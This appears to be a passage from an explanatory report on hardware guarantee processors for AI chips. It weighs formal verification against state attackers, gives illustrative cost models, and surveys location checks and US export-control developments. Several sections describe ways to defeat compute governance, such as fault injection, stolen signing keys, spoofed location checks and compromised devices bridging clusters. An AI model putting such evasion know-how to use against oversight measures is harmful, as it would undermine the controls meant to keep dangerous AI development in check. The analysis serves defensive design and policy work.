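A valid signature shows only that the guarantee processor is reachable, not that data passes through it. An owner might leave it connected to answer challenges but send data to the accelerator by another route. To prevent this, the accelerator could accept only data that its guarantee processor had encrypted or authenticated. Protocol-checking tools could analyse the exchange, but the check would happen inside the accelerator. Pairing the two in this way would therefore add part of a closed chip to the trusted computing base, and the owner could attack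 that part with fault injection.

Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's own die would avoid most of this. Petrie and Aarne note that both would then come from the same mask, so nobody could divert one without the other. But the guarantee processor would have to use the accelerator's advanced manufacturing process, in which trojans are probably harder to see, and each destructive inspection would use up an entire accelerator. A separate chip could use an older process, which would let inspectors examine it more reliably, but it would need a pairing mechanism that the accelerator's manufacturer would have to build and open to outside review.

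## How much formal verification adds against a state

A state could get around a correct proof by injecting faults, opening enclosures or altering chips in the factory. The case for proving the firmware anyway is mainly economic:

1. States will look for flaws in the guarantee processor.
2. A state that finds a software flaw can use it on every chip it owns at almost no extra cost.
3. A proof removes a class of such flaws.
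4. Physical attacks cost money for each chip.
5. A proof therefore forces the state to use the more expensive method.

How well this argument works depends on who is attacking and how many chips they need to defeat.

### Four settings

Petrie and Aarne consider four settings in which somebody might attack a guarantee processor.

| Setting | Likely attacker | Chips the attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|
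| Domestic oversight | A company that wants to avoid detection | Many, to evade a compute limit |
| Treaty checking | A state that wants to avoid detection | Many, to evade a compute limit |
| Treaty enforcement | A state that may break the treaty openly | Thousands or millions |
| Protection of AI systems | Outside thieves or rogue employees | Perhaps one |

A company that cheated its own regulator would probably tell only a few trusted employees, because others might report it. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to prefer methods it could deny. It might buy information about a firmware flaw, exploit an ambiguous rule, or tamper with a few devices and report them as lost. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret programme, and thousands if it no longer cared about being detected.

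O'Gara and colleagues include a milder kind of attacker, a chip owner who spends little and strongly wants to avoid discovery. Ordinary testing and signed firmware might be enough against such an owner. The case for formal verification is stronger when the attacker has the resources for a long search for flaws.

### Cheaper searches for flaws

AI has reduced the cost of searching for flaws. The AI model that broke the HAWK signature scheme in 2026 needed about 60 hours and $100,000. If an expert costs $200,000 a year, employing 1,000 experts for a year costs as much as 2,000 searches like that one. HAWK's weakness was mathematical, so this is only a rough guide to the cost of finding firmware bugs. But it suggests that companies and smaller states could soon afford searches that once required a major power's budget.

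The developers can run the same AI models on their firmware before releasing it. However, they need to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose the firmware has *n* flaws, the developers find each with probability *d*, and the attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability *a*. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))*ⁿ*.

If there are 20 flaws, the developers have a 90% chance of finding each one, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one they miss, the attacker has a 64% chance of success. If the developers' chance of finding each flaw rises to 99%, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10%. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the developers because they search first.

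If its assumptions hold, a proof raises *d* to 1 for every flaw that would violate the proved property, but it doesn't change *d* for other flaws.

Conventional review has a poor record by comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. It also cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component, in 2020. The attack measured how long the component took to produce signatures, so a proof that the signing code ran in constant time would have ruled it out.

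### Other attacks that scale

The economic argument is weakest where it concludes that a proof would leave only expensive attacks. Petrie and Aarne list six types of attack, and several of those that would remain also become cheap once the attacker has done the initial work.

| Attack | Cost of defeating each further chip | What a proof could do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a firmware flaw | Almost nothing | Rule out flaws that violate the proved property |
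| Exploiting a badly specified rule | Almost nothing | Nothing, if the program follows the bad rule correctly |
| Physical tampering | Labour, equipment and ruined chips | Cover some faults, but not a breached enclosure |
| Using a backdoor from design or manufacture | Almost nothing, if every chip contains it | Expose some backdoors in the logic, but none added in the factory |
| Secretly joining clusters | Cables and perhaps a few altered devices | Nothing about unmonitored cables |
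| Stealing keys that authorise devices or updates | Almost nothing | Show that no permitted command releases a key, but not prevent bribery or physical theft |

A developer who learned how to disguise forbidden training as permitted work could repeat the trick on every chip. A proof would show only that the classifier had followed its specification. An attacker who stole enough update keys could sign new firmware for the whole fleet, even if engineers had proved the old version correct.

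Formal verification therefore adds the most where the designers have already made these other attacks difficult. A FLOP cap helps because its rule is short and exact. Requiring signatures from several governments makes stolen update keys less useful, and inspections can reveal secret cables.

Software flaws can also stop being useful to a state. If the parties discover a flaw, they can release a repair, and expiring licences would force owners to install it within a few months. To keep a flaw secret, a state might not use it until the day it left the treaty. If the flaw also let the state bypass the licence check, the repair would never reach its chips.

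### An illustrative cost model

A simple model shows how much difference a proof could make. Its figures are invented, except for the price of an H100, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts at $30,000 based on a 2023 report.

Suppose a state needs 100,000 working, unrestricted chips. Each physical attempt to defeat a guarantee processor costs $5,000 and succeeds 80% of the time. A failed attempt triggers the enclosure's tamper response, which destroys the accelerator.

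The state needs 125,000 attempts to free 100,000 chips, and these attempts cost $625 million. The 25,000 failures also destroy chips worth $750 million. The total is $1.375 billion, or $13,750 per freed chip. Buying 100,000 new chips would cost $3 billion, so the guarantee adds about 46% to the price of an unrestricted cluster.

In general, if the state needs *N* chips, each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a chip is worth *V*, the expected cost is

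*N*(*c* + (1 − *p*)*V*)/*p*.

The result is very sensitive to the success rate.

| Success rate | Cost of attempts | Value of ruined chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.53 billion | $0.16 billion | $0.68 billion |
| 80% | $0.63 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.38 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| 20% | $2.5 billion | $12 billion | $14.5 billion |

At a success rate of 50%, the ruined chips alone are worth as much as a new cluster. But an attacker who practises on thousands of identical devices should improve. If the success rate rose to 95% and each attempt cost $1,000, the total cost would be only about $263 million.

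The comparison with the price of new chips is useful only if the state can buy unrestricted ones. If every chip on the market came with a guarantee processor, the state would instead compare the cost of the attack with the value of the model it wanted to train, and some governments might be willing to pay $1.375 billion for a military advantage.

Suppose the state could instead find a firmware flaw for a fixed cost of $50 million, or $500 per chip across 100,000 chips. A proof that ruled out all such flaws would raise the cost of the cheapest attack on those chips from $50 million to $1.375 billion, if no other cheap attack worked. But physical tampering would already be cheaper for an attacker who needed fewer than about 3,600 chips, so the proof would not raise that attacker's costs.

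The time a physical attack takes may deter a state more than its cost. Petrie and Aarne note that the scale of such an attack depends on the available equipment and the time each modification takes. If each team could make one attempt a day, 500 teams would need 250 working days to make 125,000 attempts. After an open breach of the treaty, other governments would have most of a year to respond, whereas a software exploit might remove the restrictions on the whole cluster in a day.

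### When one device is enough

The model fails when the attacker needs only one device. At an 80% success rate, the expected cost of the first success is $13,750. Even if only one attempt in 100 succeeded, it would be about $3.5 million. O'Gara and colleagues write that frontier developers each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so stealing a finished AI model this way could cost far less than developing one.

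A proof would still help to protect a model from outsiders. A remote thief cannot open the enclosure, and might have to rely on a software flaw or a stolen password. In this case the chip's owner also wants the protection to work, so they will keep the hardware intact and control who enters the building. A proof would be much less useful against a rogue employee who could take a device to a laboratory.

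A stolen signing key can have much wider effects than the loss of one device, because whoever holds it can imitate that device in software. O'Gara and colleagues describe a simpler way to cheat location checks, in which the owner loads the key onto another chip in a permitted country and that chip answers for the missing one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends making keys revocable so that a theft does not create a permanent vulnerability, but someone must first notice the theft. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by the physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but a state would have a strong incentive to learn to imitate the fingerprints.

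Limits on cluster size have a similar weakness. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Each cluster calculates gradients, the proposed corrections to the model's weights. The bridges could exchange averaged gradients so that all the clusters trained the same model.

Suppose a treaty limits clusters to 1,000 chips, and a state has 100 clusters. The state could bridge them by compromising two devices in each. At $13,750 per device, compromising all 200 would cost $2.75 million, or 0.2% of the cost of freeing all 100,000 chips. The bridges might be slow. Gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take up about 1.3 TB at two bytes per parameter, and a single 128 GB/s connection would need more than ten seconds to send them. The state could exchange gradients less often, or compromise 20 devices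 in each cluster for $27.5 million.

If the uncompromised devices accepted the bridges as genuine, no proof about their firmware would stop this attack. The designers would have to limit what one compromised device can do, for example by capping how much data any device can send out of its cluster.

### Proof, physical security and inspections

Dalrymple's original vision makes the most ambitious case for proof, because it relied on devices with no software bugs. Its concern about bugs has become more pressing as AI has made them easier to find. A state could search for bugs in secret for years, and no amount of testing can show that it will find none.

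O'Gara and colleagues take a more moderate position in their report on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They write that formal verification of software under various attack conditions could provide strong evidence of security. They think that proving every component correct in all relevant circumstances would probably be infeasible, but that proving the most security-critical ones correct may be worth the effort.

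The case for giving formal verification a lower priority starts with the weakness of everything around the firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and two co-authors, lists formal verification as one way to test software for flaws. It recommends a narrow design for this purpose and describes the method as technically ambitious. Its main list of research problems instead includes comparing scanned chips with their published designs, building tamper-proof enclosures and analysing network traffic. One expert interviewed for the report said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had managed to obtain.

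If a state can open the enclosure or corrupt the factory, money spent on perfect firmware may be wasted. Baker, Kulp, Heim and their co-authors nonetheless write that a small operating system for compliance checking could be a good candidate for formal verification. Kulp also helped write the workshop report.

Cost would also rarely force the designers to choose between proof and other security measures. At the seL4 team's rates, proving the start-up code, update check and FLOP counter might take about one person-year. Even if that cost $3 million, it would add $30 per chip across 100,000 chips, or 0.1% of their price. Petrie and Aarne suggest that extra costs typically become a significant burden at around 1–2%. A shortage of specialists or a tight schedule could still force a choice.

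A third position is that modest technical security could be enough when combined with inspections and intelligence. Petrie and Aarne argue that the system only needs to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with making secret violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme for years after joining.

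*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes a better case for combining methods. It proposes six largely independent layers: security features on the chip, taps on network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. FlexHEG is its example of a network tap. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six together would detect it 98% of the time. If the state defeated all three technical layers, the three that depend on people would still detect it 88% of the time.

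The 50% figure is only an illustration. The report says it is unclear how effective the human layers are, and that the technical layers could probably be circumvented without substantial further research.

How well the layers detect cheating depends partly on how the state cheats. Suppose everyone involved in a violation has a 1% chance of revealing it. If a software exploit involves 12 people, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 11%. If 500 two-person teams tamper with chips, the chance is more than 99.9%. Real accomplices would not decide independently, but a secret is clearly harder to keep among 1,000 people than among 12.

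Physical tampering also leaves damage that inspectors can find. If a state had tampered with every chip in a cluster, and inspectors had only a 5% chance of recognising the damage on each chip, examining 100 chips would still reveal it with a probability of about 99%. If the state had instead used a software flaw, inspectors could examine every chip and find no damage.

In a treaty setting, the best argument for proving the firmware is that a proof can help inspectors and intelligence agencies by leaving the state with methods of cheating that need more people and produce more evidence. A proof therefore adds more to an agreement with credible inspections than to one without them. It adds little if one stolen key is enough to cheat, because a small team could steal the key and the affected device might never reach an inspector.

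### Location checks and current law

Treaties that rely on guarantee processors are still proposals, but US export controls are already encouraging simpler checks on AI chips. Of Petrie and Aarne's four settings, these controls are closest to domestic oversight, because a national regulator checks companies that want to keep their access to chips. Smugglers and foreign governments may also be involved.

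The most relevant proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips, either by checking their location or by monitoring inventories. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed to include them, but Congress had not yet passed the package. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures under consideration would pass.

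The Act might not require new hardware. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow facility inspections, company attestations, or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. The bill also rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch, so it would not create the kind of enforcement that flexHEG's designers describe.

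Nvidia has started to act before the law requires it to. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and can help verify their location and identity. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

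Fleet Intelligence is much less ambitious than a guarantee processor. According to Converge Digest, it uses a read-only software agent, which Nvidia has open-sourced so that others can audit it. It can monitor Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, but cryptographic attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The agent runs on the owner's computers, without a separate processor or a secure enclosure to protect it.

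A regulator can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip must be within 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so a regulator who assumed an ordinary fibre connection would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. O'Gara and colleagues warn that private or satellite links could make a chip seem closer than it is. Delaying the reply is less useful to a cheat, because the regulator can treat any chip that might be in a forbidden area as if it were there.

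Engineers could prove that the chip's firmware signs only fresh numbers and never releases its key, but a location check would still show only where the key is, which might not be where the chip is. Voltgrid News also reports an estimate that these checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip, which has become a legal question. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If the rule uses the existing US formula, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand,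 an H100 scores about 15,800 points and the limit is about 760 H100s.

A guarantee processor could help a data centre prove that it stayed below that limit without giving the regulator access to its customers' work. The processor could count the computation in each customer's jobs and sign the total. But it would have to rely on other evidence of who each customer really was, because a Chinese company could rent the chips through a firm in another country.

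Protecting AI models may be a more promising first use for verified components. Petrie and colleagues expect export controls and demand for model security to be the two main forces behind flexHEG's development. Companies already use confidential computing to protect models, and they would benefit from better start-up and signing code even if no treaty required it. The owner would be trying to keep attackers out, so engineers could test the verified code in real data centres before anyone had to rely on it against a hostile state.
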